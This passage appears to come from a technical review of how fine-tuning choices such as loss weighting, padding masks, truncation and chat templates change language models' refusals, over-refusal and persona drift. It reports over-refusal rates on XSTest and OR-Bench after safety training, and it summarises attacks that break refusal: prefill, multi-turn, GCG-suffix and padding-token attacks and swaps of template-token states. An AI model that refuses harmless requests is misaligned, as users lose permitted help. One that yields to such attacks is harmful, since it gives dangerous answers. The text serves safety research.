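The refusals' combined gradient is more than a fifth as large as the answers', although the refusals have only one thirty-sixth as many tokens. Real gradients are less regular, but the example shows how a model can still learn a consistent behaviour from examples that carry a small share of the weight.

This may explain why a few refusals are often enough to teach a model to refuse. In the earlier work that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites, refusals made up about 5% of the examples. If answer lengths matched those in the batch above, refusals would carry only 0.2% of the weight under the token average. A developer can't conclude from a low share that a model has learned little about refusing.

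### Experiments that changed the weight of refusals

No experiment found so far compares the token and conversation averages and then measures refusal. Two experiments change the weight in other ways.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They mixed 500 safety examples into 5,000 examples of each task. Of the safety examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer.

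The training loss was the sum of two averages, one over task tokens and one over safety tokens. Safety examples made up only 9% of the data, but in any small batch that contained them, they counted as much as all the task examples combined. In a control condition, the same examples stayed in the batches with a weight of zero. The table shows averages over three task orders.

| Model | Weight of safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench-Hard) |
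|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 71.2% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 41.7% | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |

With full weight, the models almost stopped answering harmful requests, but they also refused about a quarter of the harmless ones in XSTest. Scores on the three tasks barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the over-refusal.

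The mix of safety examples mattered as well. In a variant that also trained Mistral to match its original outputs, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado lowered the share of refusals in the mix from 70% to 50%. They tested two task orders. In one, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 59% to 48%, while the share of harmful requests answered rose from 8% to 14%. In the other, refusals fell from 65% to 50%, while the share of harmful requests answered rose from 7% to 8%.

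This is direct evidence that including refusals in the loss changes refusal behaviour, and that the side effects can be severe. But it only compares including all refusals with including none, so it doesn't show what would happen between 2.7% and 40%, where the effect might already have levelled off.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, changed the weight of individual tokens. Their basic method trains a model to refuse even after its answer has begun with harmful text, and also trains it away from harmful answers. The weighted version gives each refusal token a weight of

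$$\beta_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}\right)^{1/5}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the token's probability under a safety-trained model, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a reference model. If safety training has made a token such as "cannot" ten times as likely, that token gets a weight of about 1.6.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, unweighted | Llama 3 8B, weighted | Gemma 2 2B, unweighted | Gemma 2 2B, weighted |
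|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that starts the answer for the model | 5.5% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Attack over several turns | 48.9% | 44.7% | 52.5% | 34.7% |
| Attack with an optimised suffix (GCG) | 9.3% | 9.3% | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| Refusals on XSTest | 40.7% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.0% |

The weighting reduced the success of most attacks or left it unchanged, and it raised refusals on XSTest by 3.3 points in both models. Zhao, Cai and colleagues report a refusal rate of 40.9% for Llama 3 8B before their training, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report 4.8%. The two teams must have scored the test differently, so the increase is more informative than the rate itself.

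Other researchers use weights to limit over-refusal. *GRAIT* (2025) weights "I don't know" training examples by their estimated influence on the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) proposes giving less weight to harmful examples that resemble harmless requests the model tends to refuse. Both methods base weights on content, whereas an averaging rule bases them only on length.

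Together, these results make it plausible, though unproven, that switching from the token average to the conversation average makes a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, when most refusals in the data are short. The conversation average also gives more weight to short helpful answers, so a model trained on many brief, helpful replies to suspicious-looking questions might over-refuse about as often as before, or even less. A developer who changes the rule should check which short answers the data contain and measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests again.

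### When masks fail

Document masks are easy to get wrong because the software often gives no warning of a problem. Hugging Face's *Padding-free training* describes two ways to mark where packed conversations begin and end. A developer can prepare the boundaries in advance, or the software can infer them from position numbers that restart with each conversation. The second method works only for standard attention and only when the batch has a single row.

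Many newer models replace some of their attention layers with linear attention or similar designs. These layers keep a running summary of the text, updated at every token. A convolution layer combines each token with a few just before it. Neither kind of layer uses position numbers to detect where a conversation starts, so information from one conversation carries over into the next unless the software resets these layers in between.

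Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 have linear-attention layers, which keep a running state. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a model that relies mainly on Mamba layers, which also keep one. For such models, Hugging Face says to supply an explicit index of which conversation each token belongs to. Even with this index, the model falls back to code that ignores the boundaries between conversations if the right low-level GPU software is missing. If the developer leaves out the boundaries, no warning appears, because checking for them during training would interfere with compiling the model for speed.

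Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal that a document mask has failed. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, packing with and without a mask gave nearly the same scores. Testing directly for leakage between conversations is more reliable.

Unmasked padding has had a large effect on safety, though only in finished models. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) studied ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They added up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and let the models process them as real text. This imitates a common bug in software that answers several prompts at once and pads the shorter ones to match the longest.

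The refusal test used one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 200 harmful requests. The model mostly refused with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but with 128 it gave a harmful answer to 77.5% of the requests. Padding also made answers to ordinary questions much worse in some older and smaller models. Llama 2 7B gave an empty reply to "Are you a human?" after 8 padding tokens and gibberish after 16. The Gemma models were largely unaffected.

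The result is only weak evidence about the effects of training with this bug. The models had been trained with properly masked padding, so a long run of visible padding tokens was unfamiliar input, and the experiment shows that unfamiliar input can break refusal. If the bug were present throughout fine-tuning, the model would see padding regularly and might learn to ignore it. It could then behave differently when the padding was gone, but this is conjecture.

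The study matters more for measuring safety. If researchers send harmful requests in batches and the padding mask fails, the length of the other prompts in a batch may affect whether the model refuses. A comparison of two fine-tuning methods could then show a difference in refusal that neither method caused.

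## Shortening conversations that exceed the length limit

Packing cannot make a conversation fit if it is longer than a training sequence, so the developer has to shorten it, split it or leave it out. Splitting it and repeating the system prompt in each piece is usually the safest choice, because every answer then stays with the instructions it follows. This advice comes from reasoning about what each method removes. No experiment found so far has compared the behaviour of models fine-tuned on the same conversations shortened in different ways.

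### One conversation, six methods

Suppose a conversation has a 600-token system prompt and ten messages of 450 tokens each, alternating between user and assistant. Each count includes the role marker and the end-of-turn mark. The total is 5,100 tokens, which exceeds a 4,096-token limit by 1,004.

Keeping the start of the conversation deletes the last two messages and the final 104 tokens of the eighth message, including its end-of-turn mark. Keeping the end deletes the whole system prompt and the first 404 tokens of the first message. A developer could instead drop exchanges from the middle, but would have to drop two because one frees only 900 tokens.

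Splitting a long conversation into overlapping pieces keeps all the text. The first piece could hold the system prompt and messages 1 to 6, and the second could hold messages 5 to 10. The overlap gives the answer in message 8 some recent context. Message 6 should be excluded from the loss in the second piece so that the model doesn't train on that answer twice.

| Method | Positions used | Complete answers in the loss | Of these, with the system prompt in context |
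|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the start | 4,096 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep the end | 4,096 | 5 | 0 |
| Drop two middle exchanges | 3,300 | 3 | 3 |
| Split into overlapping pieces | 6,000 | 5 | 3 |
| Split and repeat the system prompt | 6,600 | 5 | 5 |
| Discard the conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeating the system prompt takes 29% more positions than the original conversation, and the answers in messages 8 and 10 still lack the first four messages as context. Raising the limit avoids the problem if there is enough memory.

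### What the damaged examples teach

When the software keeps the start of a conversation and cuts the end, every remaining token has the same context as in the original, so the model learns nothing false from the example. But in safety data where a user works towards a harmful request over many turns, the refusal comes last, so it is the part most likely to be cut, while the assistant's cooperation with the innocent early steps remains.

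The missing end-of-turn mark matters little in this conversation, because three other answers keep theirs. In a conversation with one question and one very long answer, the cut removes the only answer's mark. The model still learns correctly how likely an answer is to continue at each point before the cut, much as a medical study that ends early still gives correct survival rates up to that date. But it gets no training in stopping beyond the limit. Adding an end mark after the cut would be a worse mistake, because the model would learn to stop mid-sentence.

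Keeping the end does more harm. All five answers remain, but they follow instructions that the model can't see. If the system prompt set up a tool for hospital pharmacists, the example may train the model to discuss lethal doses with anyone. If it restricted a homework helper to schoolwork, the example trains the model to turn down ordinary requests. The method would also defeat inoculation prompting, which depends on a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour during training. The example doesn't teach the model to disobey a system prompt that is present, though it does give the model one less example of obeying one. (Some developers leave out system prompts on purpose, which is a different matter because they can choose which examples to change.)

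Dropping middle turns can leave an answer that refers to something no longer there, such as "the second option above". A model trained on many such answers might refer to things that were never said, much as Ding and colleagues' models used undefined names after training on truncated code.

All these effects are conjecture. Their predicted direction is probably right because the mechanisms are simple, but the size of the effects depends on how many conversations exceed the limit and how much their system prompts differ from the model's intended default.

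### What training libraries do by default

Hugging Face has settled on keeping the start of conversations that are too long. Its library still accepts the setting that keeps the end, but has deprecated it and will remove it in version 2.0. The same applies to Hugging Face's tool for preference training. Keeping the start is better than keeping the end, but the default limit of 1,024 tokens is very short for current conversations. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* already capped the default at 1,024 tokens, or at the model's own maximum if that was lower.

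With this limit, the example conversation would keep its system prompt and 424 tokens of the first user message, and lose every answer. The default loss for conversations covers all tokens, so the model would learn from this example to write system prompts and user messages. If the loss covered only the assistant's tokens, the model would learn nothing from it. Setting the limit to "None" turns truncation off.

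Turning on packing doesn't necessarily save the text that exceeds the limit. The library's default method, a form of best-fit packing, discards it. A second method splits the conversation and keeps the excess as a separate piece. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, that piece would begin inside the eighth message and contain 554 answer tokens without the system prompt, so it would have the same fault as keeping only the end of the conversation. The third method is concatenate-then-split.

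Training software from Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, can cut from either end, but by default it cuts prompts and user messages before it cuts answers. This preserves the text that the model learns to write but loses text that explains why it should write it. EasyDeL, a smaller library, keeps the end by default in preference training, according to its settings page, *dpo config*, whereas Hugging Face's library keeps the start. A team that moves its preference data from Hugging Face's library to EasyDeL could therefore start losing system prompts instead of the ends of answers without changing any data.

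### Preference pairs can suffer unequal damage

Truncation may damage only one of the two answers in a preference pair. For example, a 3,600-token prompt that starts with a 600-token system prompt might have a preferred answer of 300 tokens and a rejected answer of 900. If the prompt and answer together are limited to 4,096 tokens, only the rejected answer is too long, by 404 tokens.

If the software keeps the start, the rejected answer loses its last 404 tokens. This does little harm if the answer was bad from the beginning. But if it opened with sound general advice and gave dangerous instructions only at the end, the cut removes the instructions, and training then lowers the probability of the sound advice.

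The cut also removes the end-of-turn mark from only one of the two answers. Here the preferred answer keeps its mark, so training should make the model slightly more likely to stop. If the preferred answer were the long one, only the rejected answer would have a mark, and training would discourage stopping.

Keeping the end causes a different problem if the software cuts each combination of prompt and answer separately. The preferred answer keeps the full prompt, while the rejected answer keeps only the last 196 tokens of the system prompt and everything after it. The two answers then no longer respond to the same prompt, which the method requires. In the theory behind direct preference optimisation, the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

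$$\beta\, r(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $r(y)$ is the score defined earlier and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. When both answers have the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels out of the difference between their rewards, which is why the loss can ignore it. If the prompts are $x$ and $x'$, a term remains that the loss leaves out:

$$\beta\,[\log Z(x) - \log Z(x')]$$

The model may learn to avoid the rejected answer mainly when half the system prompt is missing, which will not normally happen in use.

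The most extreme case is a prompt that fills the whole limit. If the software keeps the start, neither answer has any tokens left, so both scores are 0. The loss is then

$$-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

regardless of what the model has learned, and the pair has no effect on training. With the default limit of 1,024, this would happen to every pair with a prompt of 1,024 tokens or more. Those are the pairs most likely to teach a model to obey a detailed system prompt or to refuse late in a long conversation. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens or what it does to a finished model, so any effect on safety is conjecture.

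### Does truncated training cause persona drift?

A model whose training conversations all stop at 4,096 tokens is never trained to stay in character beyond that point. This could contribute to persona drift, the gradual loss of an assigned or default character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites two studies that observed such drift. In 2024, Kenneth Li and others found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation between two instances of Llama 2 70B. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and others, 2026) identified a direction in a model's internal activity along which its character shifts during long conversations. The shift was largest when the conversation turned to the model's own nature or involved a vulnerable user.

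Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) ran the longest test, in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. They tested three models from 2024 and 2025 under three conditions: with a system prompt for a sarcastic persona, with one for a cold, machine-like persona, and with no persona prompt. Under each condition, each model replied to 100 scripts of 100 user messages, for a total of 90,000 replies. DeepSeek-V3, one of the three models, also rated every reply from 1 to 7 on qualities such as rudeness and empathy. The table shows how far each persona's ratings were from the same model's ratings without a persona prompt.

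| Model | Persona | Distance early on | Distance late in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Cold | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Cold | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cold | 2.97 | 2.51 |

All three models moved towards their defaults, but Gemini barely moved when playing the sarcastic persona. Stability also has a downside, since in a separate test with a harmful persona, Gemini went along with it in all 100 trials, while GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode it every time and DeepSeek's service blocked every attempt.

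The rating method could have exaggerated the drift. For each reply, the judge received three examples with human ratings, chosen to match the persona and the stage of the conversation. If the examples for late replies had milder ratings, they could have lowered the judge's scores for those replies. This can't fully explain the drift, because Gemini's sarcastic replies were rated the same way and hardly changed.

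Reani and colleagues tested already trained models whose training data and truncation settings they did not control. Their results show that drift happens, but not whether truncation contributes to it.

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned models on truncated dialogue and measured drift. They trained three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters to imitate real participants in court hearings, school board meetings and council meetings. Each training example had up to 1,024 tokens of preceding discussion, followed by the line to imitate. If the cut fell inside a speaker's sentence, they kept the speaker's name and added an ellipsis to mark the missing text.

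They then simulated whole meetings and used a classifier to guess who was speaking. Between the early and late parts of a meeting, the classifier's accuracy changed on average by 0.128 for models with only a system prompt and by 0.080 for fine-tuned models. In the court simulations, accuracy fell by 0.383 for the untuned GPT-OSS model and by only 0.034 for the fine-tuned one.

Every fine-tuned model was trained on truncated dialogue, so without an untruncated model for comparison, the results don't show that truncation is harmless or helpful. Fine-tuning could have helped simply because the models learned how each person talks. The simulations also cut the history to 1,024 tokens, the same limit used in fine-tuning. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that this match explains why the fine-tuned models often became more recognisable as a meeting went on, since early in a meeting they had less context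 than in training.

The averages also make the improvement look more certain than it is. Fine-tuning reduced drift in 12 of 18 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and fine-tuning made no difference, a result at least that good would occur about 12% of the time.

An experiment could isolate the effect of truncation by fine-tuning two models on the same lines, one with 1,024 tokens of context and one with the full discussion, and then running both with the full history. If the model trained on short context drifted more, truncation would be the likely cause.

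### When the context disappears at run time

A trained model can also lose its instructions during use, because an application may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary when a conversation nears the context limit. The resulting behaviour can look the same as a weakness from training. Restoring the missing text should fix the problem if shortening caused it, whereas a weakness from training should remain.

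This makes persona studies harder to interpret. Reani and colleagues used a sliding window for long conversations, which limits how much of the history the model sees. They did not vary the window, so some of the drift may come from lost context. Gemini stayed sarcastic, which suggests that its system prompt was not cut, but a model can also stay sarcastic by imitating its own recent replies.

Another experiment by Merrill and Srivastava provides the best measurement of what a missing system prompt does. They removed the prompt and measured how often a generated line passed as the real speaker's (the "fool rate") and how often the classifier named the right speaker.

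| Model | System prompt | Fool rate | Right speaker named | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | Full | 0.29 | 0.23 | 20.37 |
| Not fine-tuned | None | 0.08 | 0.09 | 18.22 |
| Fine-tuned | Full | 0.57 | 0.39 | 10.31 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 0.29 | 0.20 | 10.48 |

Without the prompt, the fool rate fell by almost three quarters for the untuned models and by about half for the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models without a prompt were still as convincing as the untuned models with a full prompt. Perplexity barely rose in one case and fell in the other, so it again did not reflect the drop in fool rate.

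Losing part of a prompt isn't always harmful. When Merrill and Srivastava removed only a statistical profile of the speaker's habits, the fine-tuned models' fool rate rose to 0.80. They suggest that the profile conflicted with what the models had learned in training.

This is direct evidence that removing a system prompt weakens an assigned persona. However, the prompt was missing from the start, as it was when *One Battle After Another* found that Gemini-3-pro followed instructions for fewer turns without a system prompt. In a real application, the prompt would more likely disappear after many turns, when the model's earlier replies might maintain the persona for a while. No measurement found so far covers that case, or how replacing old turns with a summary affects system-prompt adherence.

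Summaries carry a further risk, because an error in one can persist after the original text is gone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, analyse a similar problem in assistants that keep a record of a user's preferences. They argue that such assistants go wrong partly by revising the record too readily. Let $M_0$ be the initial log-odds of the correct preference against a particular wrong one. Suppose that each turn has a probability $\rho$ of bringing misleading evidence, which lowers the log-odds by $\gamma$ on average, and that the other turns bring no evidence either way. If the assistant accepts everything, the expected log-odds after $T$ turns are

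$$M_0 - \rho\gamma T$$

With initial odds of 20 to 1, $M_0$ is about 3. If one turn in ten is misleading and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the assistant will on average no longer favour the correct value after 60 turns. The analysis covers a model's estimates about its user, so applying it to the model's own character is conjecture. But a summary that records a passing joke as a change of tone could plausibly shift the character in the same way.

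### Drift when nothing is missing

Drift also occurs in conversations short enough that truncation at run time is unlikely to be the cause. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had models play customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations of about ten turns. At each turn, they compared the model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. The gap between the two, $D$, fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing steadily. To estimate that level, they fitted the change from one turn to the next as

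$$\Delta D = a + bD$$

With a negative $b$, the gap tends to shrink when it is above $-a/b$ and grow when it is below, so it settles at that level. For Llama 3.1 8B, the level was 20.4. When the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, it fell to 17.6, and ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal also improved. The original goal was probably still in context, so the reminders seem to have made the model use an instruction it already had.

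The claim that drift levels off is less well supported than the effect of the reminders. Random fluctuations alone would make $b$ negative, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. Data from ten turns also provide little evidence about what happens after a hundred.

Each model also seems to drift in its own direction. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved from a shared starting point towards a style characteristic of that model. This happened even when both copies had neutral roles, and repeated runs ended in similar styles. A conversation partner can also cause drift. When different models debated, Claude Haiku 4.5 pulled its partners strongly towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

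The subject of the conversation also affects how far a persona drifts towards the model's default. In Reani and colleagues' study, the sarcastic persona moved 0.67 points closer to the default over 100 turns about entertainment, and 1.55 points closer when the subject was finance, medicine or mental health. For the cold persona, the figures were 0.29 and 0.62. Every conversation had the same number of turns, so a pull towards a polite, caring default explains the difference better than a limit on how many turns a model can stay in character, especially since that default matters most when a user is ill or distressed.

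These findings make it unlikely that truncation during fine-tuning is the main cause of persona drift. They don't rule out that it contributes, because the studies did not control how the models were trained. Truncation might help explain why some models drift faster than others, but testing that would require models that differ only in how their training conversations were shortened.

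## Choosing the chat template and the system prompt in training examples

Developers also have to choose the format of the training conversations, including whether to give them a system prompt. Fine-tuning seems to change a model's behaviour most when prompts use the same format as the training examples. When teaching a harmless task, developers should therefore usually leave the safety prompt out of the training examples and add it when the model is in use.

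### What a chat template fixes

A chat template determines four things, and each can differ between training and use without causing an error.

| What the template fixes | How training and use can differ |
|---|---|
| Markers around each message | The training script writes "Question:" and "Answer:" as plain text, but the finished model runs with chat markers. |
| Default system prompt | The training script supplies an empty system message. The deployed software supplies none, so the template inserts its default. |
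| Reasoning text from earlier turns | The training examples keep it, but the deployed template deletes it. |
| Opening of the assistant's turn | Training answers start right after the assistant marker, but the deployed template first inserts a reasoning section. |

Default system prompts are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the data. Qwen2.5's default, for example, describes the model as a helpful assistant and gives its name and maker.

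Reasoning text can also cause a mismatch between training and deployment. If a conversation has three answers, each preceded by reasoning, and the model trains on it as one sequence, the model learns the third answer with the reasoning for the first two in context. Many deployed templates delete old reasoning to save space, so the model won't see that earlier reasoning in use. Splitting the conversation into three examples, each with reasoning only for its last answer, removes the mismatch. Any effect of the mismatch on safety is conjecture.

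The opening of the assistant's turn can affect safety even when the model's weights stay the same. Qwen3, a model family from 2025, can answer with or without visible reasoning, and its template turns reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two settings on harmful requests. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The differences were significant in paired tests for the three smaller models. The cause is probably the reasoning itself rather than the template's markers, but a refusal rate measured in one setting doesn't carry over to the other.

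More generally, departing from a model's chat template can weaken its refusals even if nobody has fine-tuned it further.

### A safety prompt in training can stop working

The clearest early evidence on mismatched formats comes from Lyu and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K maths problems with three random seeds for each format. One format had only the chat markers. Another added the safety prompt Meta recommends for the model, which asks for helpful, respectful, honest and safe answers.

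The harmful requests came from DirectHarm4, a set of 400 that Lyu and colleagues wrote in four categories where fine-tuned models often fail. Testing on AdvBench instead would have missed much of the damage, since the model trained and tested with plain chat markers complied with 0.26% of AdvBench requests but 11.00% of those in DirectHarm4.

| Format in training | Format in testing | Maths accuracy | Harmful compliance |
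|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain chat | 20.32% | 2.75% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.52% | 0.00% |
| Plain chat | Plain chat | 33.39% | 11.00% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.51% | 18.08% |
| Safety prompt | Plain chat | 31.59% | 6.83% |
| Plain chat | Safety prompt | 30.00% | 1.08% |

After training with the safety prompt, the model complied with 18.08% of harmful requests when the prompt was present, compared with 6.83% when it was absent.

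Using the safety prompt only in testing lowered maths accuracy by 3.5 points compared with using it in both training and testing. The difference between the harmful compliance rates, 18.08% and 1.08%, is far larger than the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 2.49 and 0.12 points, respectively). Another safety prompt, which repeats the reminder after the user's message, did better on both measures when used only in testing, with 31.26% accuracy and 0.17% harmful compliance.

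Training with one safety prompt and testing with another gave less protection. A model trained with the repeated reminder and tested with Meta's prompt complied with 10.08% of the harmful requests. Stopping training early was also a poor substitute for leaving the safety prompt out of training, which gave a better balance of accuracy and safety throughout.

The pattern held for another model and two other training tasks:

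| Model and training task | Harmful compliance, prompt in both | Harmful compliance, prompt in testing only | Task score, prompt in both | Task score, prompt in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, school maths | 18.08% | 1.08% | 33.51% | 30.00% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school maths | 27.00% | 4.50% | 73.09% | 72.40% |
| Llama 2 7B, medical conversations | 3.75% | 1.50% | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Llama 2 7B, general instructions | 21.50% | 2.50% | 52.95% | 66.04% |

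(The last task score is accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, and the results in that row come from a single run.)

The loss of accuracy was therefore small or absent outside the main experiment. The amount of harm also depended on the task. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken safety most, so maths may be unusually damaging.

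The method doesn't fully restore the original model's safety. Under an automated attack that adds an optimised string to each request, the original Llama model with the safety prompt failed on 2% of requests. The model fine-tuned on plain chat and tested with the safety prompt failed on 15%.

### Why leaving the prompt out helps

In the maths data, every example with a safety prompt continues with a direct answer, so training associates the prompt with answering. If the prompt is left out of training, this association doesn't form, and the model is more likely to keep its earlier association between the prompt and refusal. Lyu and colleagues started from a similar idea, that any compliance learned from harmless data should appear most readily in the format used in training. They do not explain why the maths skill carries over to a new format while the safety prompt keeps its effect there.

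If this explanation is right, adding refusals to the training data should repair the association. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests paired with safe responses. Harmful compliance fell from 15.75% to 2.50% in a single run with the safety prompt in both training and testing, and was 0.75% with the prompt only in testing.

Training on refusals helped less with unfamiliar requests. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that begin like a maths problem and end with a harmful request. After training on refusals, the model that had the safety prompt in both training and testing complied with 12 of them, while the model that had it only in testing complied with 4. The original model with the safety prompt complied with none. This is a narrow test, because all 100 requests are for much the same thing, a social media post encouraging dangerous behaviour.

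### Training without chat markers

No experiment found so far repeats Lyu and colleagues' comparison on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest later test uses models from 2024 and removes the chat markers instead of the safety prompt. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studies distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". The training data were 15,000 general instructions with answers, formatted either with each model's usual chat markers or as plain text. All tests used the chat template.

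| Student | Training format | Harmful compliance (SORRY-Bench) | Harmful compliance (HarmBench) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 26.72% | 12.18% | 19.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Plain text | 27.36% | 29.81% | 24.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chat | 30.86% | 39.75% | 29.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 16.04% | 11.56% | 22.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Plain text | 19.18% | 14.25% | 23.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Chat | 51.36% | 19.56% | 30.18 |
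| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 36.29% | 17.69% | 22.46 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Plain text | 34.93% | 17.81% | 23.96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Chat | 40.99% | 30.81% | 28.95 |

The chat format did more damage in all six comparisons. In ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, it did more damage in five of six. The exception was Gemma on HarmBench.

The plain-text students also learned much less of the task, at least when tested with the chat template, so they may be safer partly because training changed them less. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the distilled plain-text Llama student scored lower on the task than a Llama model fine-tuned in the ordinary way with chat markers, yet complied with more harmful requests. But the two models also differ in training method, so the comparison doesn't rule out the explanation.

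They also gave the teacher and student different formats. Most of the damage seems to require the same format for both, although they concluded that the student's format matters most. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench was 51.36% when both used the chat format, but only 18.33% when the student used chat and the teacher plain text. For Llama on HarmBench, matched formats gave 29.81% and 39.75%, while mixed formats gave 11.44% and 13.44%, close to the original 12.18%.

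### How refusal depends on the end of the template

The last part of the template comes between the user's request and the first word of the answer. In Llama 3, it includes the marker that ends the user's message, the word "assistant" and a line break. Leong, Yin and colleagues (ACL 2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models rely heavily on these tokens when deciding whether to refuse. They studied six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024.

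One experiment compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length. On harmful requests, attention from the last token tended to shift from the request to the template. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one attention head focused on the noun "tea" in a harmless request but on the template word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

They then tested whether the template tokens affect the decision. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced some of its internal states with those from a harmless request, either at the request's tokens or at the template's. A simple classifier gave a compliance score $m$, from which they could calculate how far the replacement had moved the model towards complying:

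$$\frac{m_{\text{replaced}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}{m_{\text{harmless}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model was as ready to comply as it was with the harmless request. Replacing template states in a few important attention heads had a large effect, while replacing request states had little effect. In most models, this gap remained as more heads were included. Replacing template states throughout an answer also made models comply with harmful requests about as often as established attacks did, or more often.

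This is good causal evidence about existing templates, but only indirect evidence about template design, because Leong and colleagues did not train models with different templates. The template tokens come between the request and the answer, so any fixed text there might take on the same role.

This account also can't explain Lyu and colleagues' result on its own. Their plain chat format and their safety-prompt format end with the same marker, so the difference must come from how the safety prompt at the start affects the states at the end. It fits the distillation results better, since plain-text training omits the closing markers and may leave the model's behaviour at those tokens more intact.

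Comparisons between models need more care. Researchers often compare a safety-trained model's internal states in the chat format with its base model's in plain text. If $h(\text{chat})$ and $h(\text{plain})$ are a model's states in the two formats, that difference has two parts:

$$\big[h_{\text{trained}}(\text{chat}) - h_{\text{base}}(\text{chat})\big] + \big[h_{\text{base}}(\text{chat}) - h_{\text{base}}(\text{plain})\big]$$

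Only the first part comes from training. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, found that including the second part made the change from training look 2.0 to 3.9 times more complex, measured by the number of directions needed to describe most of it. Leong and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing harmful and harmless requests in the same model and format.

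### A fixed opening line can cause false refusals

Training data often fix the first words of the assistant's turn as well as its markers. Refusals, for example, tend to begin with the same apology. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests. The answers to the harmful requests explained what was wrong with them, and the researchers varied how those answers began. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that only sound harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

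| Opening of the safety answers | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Harmless requests answered (OKTest) | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight into the explanation | 71% | 60% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 44% | 46% | 2% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| Standard refusal sentence | 39% | 41% | 2% |

A polite opening phrase that didn't mention safety caused nearly as many false refusals as a standard refusal. Kim and Kim appear to have added the phrase only to the safety answers, which would explain this result. If so, it always came before an explanation of why the request was harmful, and the model would have associated it with harmful requests. Starting the helpful answers with the same phrase might remove the effect, but that needs testing.

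Varying the refusal sentence helped, but less than omitting it. However, omitting it slightly raised the model's compliance with another set of harmful requests, from 2% to 6%.

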